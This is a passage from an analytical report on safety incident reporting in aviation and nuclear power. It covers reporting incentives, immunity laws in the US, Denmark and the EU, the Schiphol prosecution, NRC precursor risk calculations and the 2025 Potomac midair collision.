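- **d** is the chance that the authorities find out without the report, from radar, a flight recorder or a colleague.
- **w** is the share of the penalty that reporting removes if they do find out that way. A complete waiver makes it 1.
- **e** is the chance that the report itself gets the pilot punished for something that would otherwise have stayed hidden.
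- **V** is what it is worth to the pilot that other people learn of the danger.
- **c** is the time and trouble of filing.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the penalty would cost a pilot $10,000 and reporting removes 90 percent of it. The pilot values the safety benefit at $100, and the form takes $50 worth of time. A trusted recipient has a 2 percent chance of exposing the pilot, and a distrusted one has a 30 percent chance.

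| Chance of detection | Recipient | Gain from filing | Cost of filing | Does the pilot file? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Trusted | $550 | $240 | Yes |
| 5% | Distrusted | $550 | $2,900 | No |
| 80% | Trusted | $7,300 | $90 | Yes |
| 80% | Distrusted | $7,300 | $650 | Yes |

On these figures, a pilot will report even to a distrusted agency once the chance of detection passes about 25 percent. Radar and recorders can therefore prompt many reports, but mostly of events the authorities would have discovered anyway, so the reports are useful more for the pilot's explanation than for revealing the event.

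If there is no chance of detection, the waiver is worth nothing. The pilot then files only if V exceeds e × F + c, which is $250 even with the trusted recipient, so a pilot who values safety at $100 stays silent. A scheme will receive reports of hidden mistakes only if the recipient almost never exposes anyone or reporters care a great deal about safety. This supports Reynard's view that NASA's scheme might survive without the waiver of penalties but not without the ban on using reports.

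Many people who write to NASA have broken no rule. For them F is zero, so their decision to report depends only on the value of safety and the effort of reporting.

Few pilots do this calculation. They act on what they believe the chances are, which may be wrong. To report, they must also recognise that something happened and know that the scheme exists. *Learning from Incidents* (Christensen, 2007), a presentation by an official of Denmark's aviation regulator, lists recognition, training and ease of use as factors in reporting, alongside fear and personal benefit.

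### The company's decision

A company can use the same inequality, but most of its exposure comes from lawsuits, investors and customers. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a company discovers a near miss involving its product. It thinks there is a 10 percent chance that outsiders will find out anyway, and that hiding the event would then add $20 million in fines and damages. Reporting therefore avoids an expected $2 million in fines and damages. The company values a safer industry at another $1 million.

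However, it thinks a report has a 30 percent chance of becoming public. Publicity would cost it $50 million: $10 million in lawsuits, $30 million in share value and $10 million in business lost to competitors. The expected cost of exposure is 0.9 × 0.3 × $50 million, or $13.5 million, and staff time adds $0.2 million, so the company does not report.

A government could change this decision in several ways. If confidentiality reduced the chance of publicity to 2 percent, reporting would cost $1.1 million and the company would report. It would also report if inspections and whistleblowers raised the chance of detection to 60 percent, because reporting would then gain it $13 million and cost it $6.2 million. Raising penalties alone is a clumsy way to get the same result, because with detection still at 10 percent, the penalty for concealment would have to exceed $127 million.

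A regulator can waive its own fines, but it cannot stop customers from leaving or a share price from falling. A safe harbour for AI developers, a legal promise of leniency for companies that disclose, would have the same limit. Companies may also be tempted to learn from their competitors' reports without contributing any of their own. Nuclear operators counter this temptation with peer pressure and shared insurance.

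### Immunity for near-collisions, 1968 to 1971

On 1 January 1968, the FAA began granting immunity to everyone involved in a reported near mid-air collision. It had asked pilots to report these incidents since 1959. In its circular *Near Midair Collision Study* (1968), the FAA said that many people apparently did not report them because they feared enforcement, and that those who did often left out useful information.

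The offer covered controllers as well as pilots, applied even if a later investigation revealed a violation, and made no exception for recklessness. Reporters gave their names, but the FAA would withhold a report from the public if the reporter asked in writing.

The FAA planned the study for one year but extended the immunity policy to the end of 1971. *Near Midair Collision Reporting* (1969) explains that the agency wanted to measure the effect of changes it was making after the first year's results. According to the FAA's official chronology, which a former controller reproduced in Get the Flick's *FAA History Lesson* (2007), the agency then let the immunity lapse because later data had confirmed those results. In *Near Midair Collision Reporting* (1972), the FAA no longer guaranteed pilots immunity, but it still asked for reports and said its response would be "positive rather than disciplinary".

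Neither the circulars nor the chronology gives the number of reports received before, during or after the programme. The episode therefore shows that the FAA believed fear was keeping people from reporting, but not how much difference immunity made.

Raw totals might not have settled the matter anyway. *Aviation Safety*, a report for Congress (Moore, 1987), describes how the FAA first counted 299 near mid-air collisions for 1984 and later raised the figure to 589. Some reports had never reached its headquarters, and others had been left out of the database because nobody had investigated them. Better record-keeping therefore almost doubled the count, with no increase in reporting by pilots. After the controllers' strike of 1981, the FAA had cited falling totals as a sign that flying was still safe. A consumer group obtained the original reports under the Freedom of Information Act and showed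 that near-collisions were rising.

Most of the hazardous near misses reported in 1968 happened in crowded airspace around large airports with air traffic control, but the NTSB found that most of that year's 38 collisions happened at or near airports without it. Controllers may have prevented many near misses from becoming collisions, or pilots at quiet airfields may have noticed and reported fewer near misses. Immunity makes people more willing to report, but their reports still aren't necessarily a representative sample.

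The immunity also applied only to incidents involving another aircraft, so it would not have covered the United crew's early descent towards Dulles in October 1974, even if it had still been in force.

### Denmark's law of 2001

Denmark's reform followed a sharp fall in reporting. In 1997, the freedom of information law forced the Danish aviation regulator to reveal the contents of reports it had received. Airlines and other operators complained, and in 1998 the regulator received half as many reports as in 1996, according to Christensen.

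This is useful evidence about companies because the immediate threat was publicity. But Christensen does not give the underlying counts or separate companies' reports from individuals'. Denmark's accident investigators also stopped sending the regulator supplementary information, which might explain part of the fall.

In 2000, the chairman of the Danish air traffic controllers' association explained on television what was stopping controllers from reporting. Parliament responded by unanimously changing the law, with effect from August 2001. According to SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024), an article in an online aviation safety encyclopedia, pilots, controllers, mechanics and airports must report listed events. A person who reports within 72 hours gets immunity from prosecution and discipline, except in cases of accidents, sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse.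 It is an offence to fail to report or to reveal a reporter's identity.

The law also gives pilots and controllers a reason to report the same event. If a pilot reports a controller's mistake, the controller keeps immunity only by reporting it too. The pilot has a duty to report, so the controller cannot count on the pilot to stay silent. In the inequality, this raises the chance of detection without weakening the waiver.

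The best-known figures come from Naviair, the company that employs Denmark's air traffic controllers. The Global Aviation Information Network's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), a guide by airlines, regulators and unions, says Naviair received 980 reports in the first year, up from 15 the year before. But the guide also says that reports of losses of separation, in which aircraft come closer together than the rules allow, rose from 15 to between 40 and 50. If the 15 reports were all losses of separation, the like-for-like increase was about threefold, which is still large.

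The official account, Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), shows an increase of more than 75 percent in reports about flight operations. In 2002 the regulator received 3,617 reports of all kinds, roughly a quarter of them about air traffic control. The increase lasted, and reports still averaged about 3,700 a year when Christensen spoke in 2007.

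Immunity was only one of several changes Denmark made. Reporting became compulsory at the same time, so some people may have reported to avoid a fine. The regulator also began collecting a category of air traffic reports it had not received before. Naviair briefed its controllers at length, let them report by computer, and set up a department of investigators who told reporters what they had found. Because Denmark changed nearly every term in the inequality at once, its experience is good evidence for the whole package but cannot show what immunity would have achieved alone.

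Elsewhere, reports have also grown after people lost some protection. According to the paper *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System*, reports to NASA grew from about 3,000 to 32,000 a year over a period in which the FAA narrowed its waiver. Air traffic grew too, and more pilots learned about the scheme, but it is hard to argue, given this growth, that reporting depends on blanket immunity.

### The prosecution at Schiphol

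On 10 December 1998, the pilots of a Delta Air Lines Boeing 767 were accelerating for take-off in poor visibility at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport when they saw a Boeing 747 being towed across the runway ahead, and they stopped in time to avoid hitting it.

SKYbrary's *B763, Delta Air Lines, Amsterdam Schiphol Netherlands, 1998* (2022) explains what went wrong in the control tower. After unclear radio messages from the tow truck, an assistant controller passed on her understanding of where the 747 was. She had no radar screen to check it against. A trainee controller saw the 747 at the runway's edge on his screen, concluded that it had finished crossing, and cleared the Delta flight to take off. His coach was also supervising the tower. A new panel of buttons for the warning lights at the runway crossings had ambiguous labels. The controllers' employer, LVNL, made 23 recommendations, all about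 matters such as equipment, staffing and communication.

Two years after the incident, a prosecutor charged all three controllers with providing air traffic control dangerously. In August 2001, a court acquitted the assistant and sentenced the other two to a fine of about $450 or 20 days in jail. In September 2002, an appeal court found all three guilty but imposed no punishment.

While the case went on, the number of incident reports from Dutch controllers fell by half. "We are still suffering because of it," LVNL's head, Eric Kroese, said in an article by Moxon. An official of Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, told Flight International that reports had not fallen similarly across Europe, which makes a general decline in traffic or incidents a less likely explanation.

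None of these accounts gives the number of reports behind the 50 percent fall, and the European figures came from a new system that controllers did not yet fully trust. The fall may partly reflect real improvements, since LVNL was correcting the faults its investigators had found, and LVNL had an interest in blaming the prosecutor.

If the prosecution did cause most of the fall in reporting, the size of the fine can hardly explain it. The appeal court acknowledged that the case had deeply affected the controllers' lives, and other controllers probably saw the penalty as years spent as a criminal suspect. The Delta crew had seen the 747, so the controllers could not have kept this incident secret by not reporting it. But the case may have convinced others that their reports of less visible mistakes could also end up in court.

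Dekker and Laursen, who research safety culture, write that every system that became confidential saw a huge increase in reports. But one of the two sources they cite is Nørbjerg, Naviair's head of incident investigation, so their claim is partly based on the Danish case and is not independent support for it.

### Just culture and the European rules

Under a *just culture*, employers and authorities punish gross negligence, wilful violations and destructive acts, but not honest mistakes. The psychologist James Reason, who wrote the foreword to the Global Aviation Information Network's guide, prefers this to a "no-blame" culture, which he thinks fails to deal with people who knowingly and repeatedly take risks. He says that when aviation organisations tried to separate culpable acts from honest mistakes, they judged only around 10 percent of the actions that contributed to bad events to be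 culpable.

The European Union wrote the idea into Regulation 376/2014, which also contains the 72-hour reporting deadlines. Article 16 has these main protections:

- Subject to national criminal law, a member state must not bring proceedings over an unpremeditated or inadvertent breach that it learned of only because someone reported it under the regulation.
- An employer must not use a report to penalise the employee who made it or any employee it mentions.
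- The protections do not cover wilful misconduct. Nor do they cover a severe disregard of an obvious risk, combined with a profound failure of professional responsibility, that causes foreseeable damage or seriously compromises safety.
- Each company must adopt internal just culture rules after consulting staff representatives, and each country must name a body that hears complaints from employees.

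Because of the word "only" in the first protection, a member state may still bring proceedings against a pilot who reported a breach if radar also revealed it. In the inequality, the rule reduces e, the risk created by the report, but does little to increase w, the reward for reporting something the authorities already know. The FAA's waiver for people who report to NASA reduces e and increases w.

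National criminal law leaves a larger gap, since three controllers at Schiphol were prosecuted under such a law. The regulation encourages countries to apply just culture in criminal cases but does not require it, according to the Dutch Public Prosecution Service's *Network of European aviation prosecutors* (2024). How safe it is for a pilot to report a mistake may therefore still depend on the country. Dutch prosecutors now follow a special instruction on aviation cases, and Spain has added just culture provisions to its Air Safety Act, according to CANSO's *The aviation and judicial sectors examine Just Culture* (2025). In September 2025, prosecutors from several countries launched a network to exchange experience on aviation cases.

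### A shortcut that managers tolerated

Suppose an airline's mechanics must inspect the top of an aircraft's tail from a platform, but the platform is usually in another hangar. For two years they have used binoculars from the ground instead. Their supervisors know this and praise them for releasing aircraft on time. One mechanic misses a crack, a colleague finds it the next day, and the mechanic reports the mistake.

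The mechanic knowingly broke a rule, and an American ASAP committee might reject the report for that reason. Under Reason's method for judging blame, which the Global Aviation Information Network reproduces, one also asks whether the procedure was workable and whether another well-motivated and equally qualified person would have done the same. Reason calls the second question the *substitution test*. If the platform was never available and every mechanic used binoculars, the organisation induced the violation and most of the responsibility moves to its managers.

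The substitution test's weakness is that it compares the mechanic with colleagues rather than with a safe standard, so everyone passes if a whole hangar neglects an inspection. Reason also proposed a *foresight test*, which checks whether an average worker would have recognised that the behaviour made a dangerous error more likely. The mechanic would probably fail it, but Reason would still apply the substitution test before deciding on blame.

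The company should probably protect the mechanic this time, provide a platform, and make clear that the shortcut must stop. A mechanic who keeps using binoculars after that has a much weaker excuse. The managers should be treated less leniently, because they could have fixed the problem and rewarded people for ignoring it.

Vermaas's *Safety first* describes a less serious case in which Dutch prosecutors reasoned similarly. A helicopter pilot landed at a castle for a television show without the necessary permission. The pilot should have checked, but the helicopter company had supplied a form showing that everything was in order, as it had on earlier jobs. The prosecutors dropped the case against the pilot, and the company paid €2,000.

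### A deliberate breach, reported promptly

Suppose a captain reaches the minimum height without seeing the runway but keeps descending, because diverting would strand the passengers overnight. The aircraft lands safely, and the captain reports the breach that evening.

Reporting quickly does not make the breach inadvertent, so the captain would get no waiver for a report to NASA, although the FAA still could not use the report as evidence. The European rules would probably not help the captain either. Under the Danish law, the captain's immunity would depend on whether the descent was grossly negligent.

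If reporting a deliberate breach does nothing to reduce the penalty, a captain who broke a rule has a strong reason to keep quiet, and the airline may not learn that its schedules are pushing crews to take risks. But with full immunity, a captain could decide in advance to break a rule, knowing that filing a report would cancel the penalty.

Partial credit is a reasonable compromise, but it will bring in few breaches beyond those that people expect the authorities to discover. If reporting a deliberate breach always halved the penalty, the pilot facing a $10,000 penalty would be certain to pay $5,000 after filing a report. Filing would therefore lower the expected penalty only if the chance of detection were above about 50 percent.

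Dutch prosecutors count openness in a person's favour. In one case, a pilot did not report a near-collision or contact the other pilot, who was badly shaken, but the two men talked it over during the investigation. Although the flying was grossly negligent and might have merited a fine, the prosecutors dropped the case on condition that the pilot taught his flying club what he had learned. Another pilot cut dangerously across the traffic at Hilversum airport, refused to discuss it properly with the airport manager, and later blamed a bird strike. The judge did not believe him and fined him €2,000, half of it conditional.

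### The case against immunity

Prosecutors can object that immunity treats one profession better than everyone else. According to SKYbrary, the aviation reporting law is the only one in Denmark that guarantees immunity for an otherwise punishable offence, so a lorry driver who nearly kills someone through carelessness has no such guarantee. Supporters can reply that immunity gives the public warnings about dangers the police would not otherwise find, although this justifies it only if somebody acts on the warnings.

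Prosecutors also argue that punishment makes people careful. The American Law Institute, a body of lawyers and judges, took this position in its 1962 model criminal code, reasoning that the threat of conviction gives people a motive to think before they act. Such a threat can make people look for risks they would otherwise have missed, so two legal scholars, Robinson and Grall, went too far when they later countered that negligent people arguably cannot be deterred because they are by definition unaware of the risk. The Schiphol trainee, however, did check his radar screen and misread it. Fear of prosecution might have made him check again, but the assistant would still have had no screen, and the buttons would still have had the same labels.

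Immunity also seems to block fewer prosecutions than its critics fear. When the FAA tried to abolish the NASA waiver in 1979, the scheme's managers examined about 3,300 FAA enquiries into possible violations. Eisenbraun writes that someone had filed a report in only 175 of them. Of those, 21 involved deliberate acts or other matters that the waiver did not cover, but FAA staff had apparently dropped them anyway.

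Bereaved families may want a court to establish who was responsible, and may not trust an industry to judge its own members. After a runway collision at Milan's Linate airport in 2001, an Italian court gave a controller and three administrators long prison sentences. Flight International said this "smacked of scapegoating", but it writes for the industry, and a bereaved family could reasonably see the sentences as justice.

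The main reply is that reporting schemes rarely stand in such a family's way. Neither the Danish law nor the NASA scheme protects people who report accidents, so prosecutors can still act when somebody dies. This makes the protection somewhat arbitrary, because a controller whose mistake leads to a near miss gets immunity, while one who makes the same mistake may go to prison if the aircraft collide.

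Victims have a stronger case against protecting companies than against protecting individual reporters. Suppose an airline confidentially reports the same fault five times, and the sixth time it occurs, someone dies. The victim's family would need the earlier reports, but not the pilots' names, to prove that the airline knew about the fault.

Someone must also decide which cases are serious enough for a prosecutor. In the Netherlands, confidential reports go to a bureau in the transport inspectorate, which forwards only those that suggest intent or gross negligence. Prosecutors discuss borderline cases with industry representatives. This protects reporters, but prosecutors cannot easily tell whether the bureau is too lenient, because they do not see the reports it holds back.

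Dutch controllers nevertheless seem to have accepted the prosecutors' role. Vermaas writes that LVNL now reports serious events to the prosecutors itself and publishes those events on its website. This suggests that people will accept some risk of prosecution if they know what can be prosecuted and trust whoever decides. But Vermaas was writing for the prosecution service and gives no figures to show whether reporting recovered.

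## Turning reports into warnings that are acted on

Once people are willing to report, those who run the scheme must work out from the reports where the danger lies. Counting the reports, the obvious method, can be badly misleading.

### Why a count of reports is not a rate of danger

The number of reports equals the number of events multiplied by the share that people report. Suppose 1,000 pairs of aircraft come too close together in one year and crews report 10 percent of these events, so the scheme receives 100 reports. The regulator then introduces a waiver and a simpler form. The next year there are 800 events, but crews report 40 percent of them, so the scheme receives 320 reports. Reports have more than tripled even though dangerous events have fallen by a fifth.

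A fall in reports while events rise is more worrying. If a prosecution then scared crews into reporting only 10 percent of events again, reports would halve to 160 even if events doubled to 1,600. A regulator that judged safety by the number of reports would think it was improving.

People also report some kinds of event more readily than others. The FAA warns users of NASA's database that whether people report an event may depend on how severe it seemed. The details in a report can also be wrong. Even senior pilots' estimates of how far their aircraft dropped in turbulence often differ considerably from the flight recorder's figures.

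Recorded data avoids part of the problem, because radar tracks two aircraft whether or not anyone reports them. Analysts can also divide the number of events by the number of flights. If flights double and close encounters rise by half, each flight is less likely to involve one.

A third remedy is to compare two independent sources. Suppose pilots report 100 close encounters in a year, controllers report 80, and 20 encounters appear in both sets. Controllers therefore reported a fifth of the encounters that pilots reported. If they also reported a fifth of all encounters, the true total is about 400:

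total ≈ (pilots' reports × controllers' reports) ÷ reports in both = (100 × 80) ÷ 20 = 400

This works only if a report from one group does not make a report from the other more likely. But a frightening encounter tends to prompt reports from both groups, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low.

### How the NRC calculates the severity of a near miss

Besides using counts, the NRC calculates how close each serious event came to damaging a reactor core. It set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme for this in 1979, after reviewers of the Reactor Safety Study recommended one.

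Analysts screen every Licensee Event Report and select those that might matter. As the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* explains, they divide these events into two types. An *initiating event* is something the safety systems must deal with, such as a loss of outside electricity. A *degraded condition* is a period when safety equipment is broken but nothing happens that requires it.

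For an initiating event, the analysts take the event as given and use a computer model of the plant to find which further failures would have led to core damage. They multiply the probabilities of the failures in each such sequence, then add the results. They treat equipment that failed as certain to fail, but give equipment that worked its ordinary chance of failing, because it might not work next time.

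Suppose a storm cuts off a reactor's outside electricity, and the plant gets through the night on its two emergency diesel generators. Consider a single sequence, with invented probabilities:

- Both generators fail: 0.002.
- A steam-driven pump, which can cool the reactor without them, also fails: 0.05.
- The crew cannot restore power in time: 0.1.

The chance of core damage is 0.002 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000. If each generator has a 0.03 chance of failing and the failures are independent, the chance of both failing is only 0.03 × 0.03 = 0.0009. The analysts use the higher figure of 0.002 because one bad batch of parts or one careless maintenance procedure can disable both generators.

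If one generator had already been out for repair that night, core damage would have required only the other to fail. The chance would have been 0.03 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.00015, or 15 times as high. The operators might have noticed no difference, since the remaining generator worked.

For a degraded condition, the analysts calculate how much the fault raised the chance of core damage while it lasted. Suppose one generator is broken for 90 days, and the plant loses outside power on average three times a century. The chance of such a loss during the 90 days is about 0.0074. Multiplying this by the difference between the two results above (0.00014) shows that the fault raised the chance of core damage by just over 1 in a million.

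That is the threshold for a precursor, so this fault would barely qualify, and it would not have qualified if the plant had found it after 80 days. The NRC calls an event *important* at 1 in 10,000 and *significant* at 1 in 1,000, and it reports significant events to Congress. For initiating events, it uses a higher threshold at some plants to exclude routine shutdowns.

Comparing plants by their number of precursors is unwise, because the threshold for counting an event as a precursor differs between plants. In July 2024, Unit 1 at the South Texas plant lost its outside power and shut down automatically. The NRC put the chance of core damage at 4 in a million, which made the event a precursor. Four months earlier, a transformer fire at the Waterford plant had caused an automatic shutdown and cut off outside power to half of the safety equipment. The calculated chance of core damage was higher,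 at 6 in a million, but the event did not count as a precursor because Waterford's threshold is 18 in a million.

The *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) gives the results for 2024. Plants filed 165 Licensee Event Reports. Analysts screened out 141 and found nine precursors among the remaining 24. They found a tenth in an inspection finding about a failed generator, for which the plant had not filed a Licensee Event Report. Two of the ten results were still preliminary. The NRC released its *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2025 Annual Report* (2026) in June 2026.

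The NRC identified 74 precursors between 2015 and 2024, the fewest in any ten-year period since the programme began. Two of them, both losses of outside power, accounted for about 65 percent of the total calculated risk. Counting events alone would have given each of those two the same weight as any of the other 72.

The calculation covers only the failures that engineers have thought to include in the model, and somebody must find a fault before it can be scored. Nobody could score the corrosion at Davis-Besse until workers came across the cavity in 2002. Even so, the method gives the NRC an agreed threshold above which an event needs attention, which the FAA lacked for aircraft that came too close together near Washington.

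### The collision over the Potomac, January 2025

On 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and American Airlines Flight 5342 collided over the Potomac River, half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft.

The helicopter was flying along Route 4, a charted path that followed the river's east bank with a maximum height of 200 feet. The airliner was descending across this route to land on runway 33. According to the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), a helicopter at 200 feet over the shoreline would have passed about 75 feet below an airliner on the normal approach, and closer if the helicopter flew farther out over the river. The two aircraft collided at about 278 feet. The helicopter's altimeter probably showed about 100 feet less than its true height, so its crew would have believed they were within the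 limit.

The tower relied on helicopter pilots to see and avoid airliners. *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026), the NTSB chair's testimony to Congress, describes how the helicopter's instructor twice told the controller that he had the jet in sight. The instructor had probably picked out the wrong lights.

Between October 2021 and December 2024, radar recorded 15,214 occasions near the airport when a helicopter and a commercial aircraft were less than one nautical mile apart horizontally and less than 400 feet apart vertically. Many of these may have been legal, because aircraft can fly this close if a pilot has agreed to keep clear by eye, and the figures do not show when that happened. On 85 occasions, all involving an arriving airliner, the two aircraft were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. That is about one for every 11,000 take-offs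 and landings.

The table shows where records of close encounters between helicopters and aeroplanes near the airport were held. ASIAS is the database in which airlines pool their safety data.

| Source | Period | Number | Who could see the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline pilots' ASAP reports | Feb 2020 – Oct 2024 | 85 | The airlines, ASIAS |
| Controllers' voluntary reports | Jan 2011 – Aug 2023 | 26 | FAA air traffic branch, ASIAS |
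| Controllers' mandatory reports | Mar 2013 – Mar 2024 | 90 | FAA air traffic branch, ASIAS |
| NASA's public database | 1988 – 2024 | 33 | Anyone |
| Army near-miss reports | Oct 2019 – Feb 2025 | 0 | The Army |
| Collision-avoidance orders in airliners' recorders | 2021 – 2024 | 78 | The airlines, ASIAS |
| Radar: within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 vertically | Oct 2021 – Dec 2024 | 85 | FAA air traffic branch, ASIAS |
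| Radar: within 500 feet, helicopter on Route 1 or 4 | Jan 2018 – Feb 2025 | 348 | FAA air traffic branch |

These figures overlap, so they can't be added together. The FAA also had a public database of near mid-air collisions, but stopped updating it in 2021 because of a software change.

A count of reports can be very misleading. Pilots in the Army brigade involved in the collision had filed no hazard reports of any kind in the previous year. Yet military helicopters made 79 percent of the flights on the routes near the airport in the 13 months before the collision. About half of all helicopter flights on the part of Route 4 where the aircraft collided exceeded the height limit at some point.

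Fear does not seem to explain this, because the NTSB found that Army crews were generally comfortable raising concerns with their superiors. Many crews may not have known that anything had happened, because only the airliner's crew gets the alert if the helicopter has no collision-avoidance equipment. One helicopter operator changed its procedures after learning that its aircraft were setting off these alerts, but the FAA had no established process for telling operators about them.

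### Why the data did not raise an alarm

The FAA's air traffic branch could see most of these records. PSA Airlines, which operated Flight 5342 for American, could see its own pilots' reports and the pooled airline data, but not the radar analyses. The Army did not take part in ASIAS or ask the FAA for data. The controllers' union had agreements to share reports with 35 airlines but none with the military. Each organisation told the NTSB that it had not identified the danger of a collision with helicopters at this airport in the data it reviewed, although ASIAS had noticed some risk near two bridges.

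Adjusting for the amount of traffic would not have revealed the problem either. Collision-avoidance equipment issued 13.9 orders to climb or descend per 10,000 flights near the airport, compared with 21.7 nationally, and the airport ranked 114th of 257. However, the equipment does not issue these orders below about 900 feet during a descent, because too many would be false alarms. Airliners crossed Route 4 well below that height, so the data had a gap where the danger was greatest. The equipment gives milder warnings lower down, but about half of the airliners using the airport were not set up to save them for analysis.

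The FAA had software that searched radar data for risky encounters. It flagged 874 around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025. Staff reviewed them one at a time, mainly to check whether anyone had broken a rule, and classed none as a near mid-air collision. Pilots and controllers reported several close calls in the same period. The reviewers had no fixed definition of "too close", so they had to use their own judgement. Nobody routinely combined the results to see where encounters clustered.

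### The warnings that people did raise

The route chart was itself a response to a near miss. In the 1980s, controllers at the same airport cleared a helicopter and a Boeing 727 to take off at about the same time on crossing paths. The NTSB then recommended publishing helicopter routes, and the first chart appeared in 1986.

In 2013 a military helicopter nearly collided with a regional jet in the same area as the later accident. Controllers at the airport formed a working group, which proposed moving Route 4 east, over a motorway and away from the approach to runway 33. Members recalled raising the idea again in later years. One remembered hearing that the route had to stay for security reasons or for the "continuity of government operations". The NTSB found no written record of the requests or any reply.

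In 2022 the group made a more modest proposal, asking the FAA to mark on the chart three "hotspots" where helicopters and aeroplanes might collide. The 2025 collision happened at one of them. The FAA's chart office refused because it used the word "hotspot" only for places on the ground, and its specification for this kind of chart did not include hotspots.

Pilots raised the issue too. In April 2024 an airline captain told NASA that a helicopter had passed about 300 feet below the plane during an approach to another runway at the airport. The controllers had given no warning, and the captain suggested better separation from the helicopters flying along the river.

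The FAA had another chance to notice the danger because its own rules required a yearly review of each helicopter chart, but it could not show the NTSB any record of these reviews for Washington. A former safety specialist at the tower said that managers often discouraged reports of aircraft coming too close because they made the tower "look bad", and that she suffered retaliation for raising problems. Other controllers told investigators that they felt comfortable reporting.

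The NTSB listed the lack of data sharing as a contributing factor, but put the FAA's failures in the probable cause. These were placing the route so close to the approach, not reviewing it, and not acting on recommendations. This ordering seems right, because only the FAA could redraw the route, although better access to data might have alerted the Army and PSA. The FAA's own controllers had identified the danger there and proposed a remedy, so more reports would probably not have made it act. A rule requiring a senior official to answer such proposals in writing, with reasons, might have helped more.

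### What changed afterwards

The FAA removed the stretch of Route 4 beside the airport from its charts on 14 March 2025, six weeks after the collision and more than a decade after controllers first proposed moving the route. It also barred the use of runway 33 during certain helicopter operations nearby. By January 2026 it had removed all of Routes 4 and 6 and adjusted several others.

The NTSB's final report contains 50 new recommendations, which are not binding. It asked the FAA to do the following:

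- Adopt an objective definition of a close encounter, and publish a database of such encounters and their locations.
- Tell everyone involved about a near-collision while the data still exist.
- Design helicopter routes that are vertically separated from the paths of arriving and departing aircraft.
- Require aircraft in busy airspace to carry ADS-B In, equipment that receives other aircraft's broadcast positions and shows them to the pilot.

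It also asked the Army to monitor flight data from its helicopters and to survey pilots about why they do not file reports.

In an NTSB simulation, equipment using ADS-B In would have alerted the airliner's crew 59 seconds before the collision. The alert they received came about 20 seconds before the collision and did not indicate where to look.

Congress has found it harder to agree on a law. In February 2026 it ordered an independent safety review of the airport's airspace, according to the Falls Church News-Press' *Beyer Delivers Floor Remarks on ALERT Act* (2026). That month a Senate bill to require ADS-B In fell one vote short in the House after the Pentagon withdrew its support. The House passed its own bill in April by 396 votes to 10, according to CBS News' *House passes aviation safety bill in response to deadly midair collision*.

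On 17 November, senators announced an agreement to require the equipment on airliners and other civilian aircraft (Funk, 2026, *Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate*). A day later, the rules for military aircraft were still under negotiation (Walsh, 2026, *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate*). This is a large gap because the collision involved a military aircraft.

### Whether reporting reduces accidents

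Individual reports have clearly led people to remove hazards, as when the FAA changed its procedures at Las Vegas after two pilots wrote to NASA. It is much harder to show that a reporting scheme lowers the accident rate.

NASA mostly measures its scheme's output. Connell (2011), in *Aviation Safety Reporting System*, counts reports, alerts and research studies, but does not estimate how many accidents they prevented. Connell also gives a more informative measure, the share of alerts that drew a response, which ranged from 24 to 49 percent a year between 1999 and 2009. Some recipients may have fixed the problem without replying, but in most cases NASA had no way of knowing.

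It is hard to tell whether a reporting scheme prevents serious accidents, partly because they are rare. Suppose a country averages four fatal airline accidents a decade, and a new scheme halves the risk. The most likely result is one or two accidents in the next decade. But if accidents happen independently, there is a 24 percent chance of seeing two or fewer even if the scheme has no effect. It could take several decades to tell whether the scheme works, and by then aircraft and training would also have changed.

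Researchers can partly avoid this by studying less serious events, which are more common. The NRC's precursors are suitable because a calculation determines which events count. Hunter found no statistically significant trend in the overall rate of precursors from 2015 to 2024, and took the lack of an increase as a sign that the plants' risk management and the NRC's oversight were working. That is possible, but we would also expect a flat rate if neither had made any difference during those ten years.

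Another difficulty is that the NASA scheme opened to all of American aviation at once, so there was no comparison group of airlines without it. Other safety improvements arrived in the same period, as they did in nuclear power after Three Mile Island.

Even with better data, dividing the credit between reports and these other improvements would be somewhat artificial, because reports often lead to the improvements. If pilots report a confusing chart and the FAA redraws it, the new chart prevents the accident, but the FAA might not have redrawn it without the reports. The collision over the Potomac also does not show that reporting is useless, because failures like it are investigated publicly and the accidents that reports prevent leave almost no trace.

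## When a report becomes public

Before the 2025 collision over the Potomac, which killed 67 people, pilots had reported helicopters and aeroplanes passing too close together near Washington. Whether the public could read these reports depended on which scheme the pilots had used. Anyone could search for reports in NASA's database, but airline pilots had also filed 85 with their own companies, and the public learned of those from the NTSB's investigation after the collision.

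### What each scheme publishes

| Scheme | What the public can see | When | What stays closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASRS (NASA) | De-identified accounts of selected reports, in a database and a newsletter | After NASA's analysts have processed them, with no legal deadline | Reporters' names, and the reports that NASA did not select |
| ASAP (airlines) | Nothing routinely, though the FAA may publish de-identified summaries | No set time | Individual reports, unless a court orders their release |
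| EU occurrence reports | Combined, anonymised figures in safety reviews | Yearly | Individual reports, except for some requests from within aviation |
| NRC event notifications | A written version of the plant's telephone call | Usually the next working day | Security details |
| Licensee Event Reports | The plant's full report | After filing, which is due within 60 days of discovery | Security details and trade secrets |
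| INPO and WANO reports | Nothing routinely | Never, unless somebody leaks them | Everything, to anyone outside the industry and its regulators |
| International Reporting System (IAEA and Nuclear Energy Agency) | Summaries of the lessons | From time to time | Full reports, to anyone outside the participating organisations |
| INES severity scale | A rating and a short description | Countries are supposed to tell the IAEA of serious events within 24 hours | The analysis behind the rating |

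INES, the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale, is the only one of these designed mainly for the public. Levels 1 to 3 are incidents and levels 4 to 7 are accidents, and each level is meant to be roughly ten times as severe as the one below. Three Mile Island was rated 5 and Chernobyl 7. The scale also covers near misses, since an event that only weakened a plant's safety defences can be rated up to level 3.

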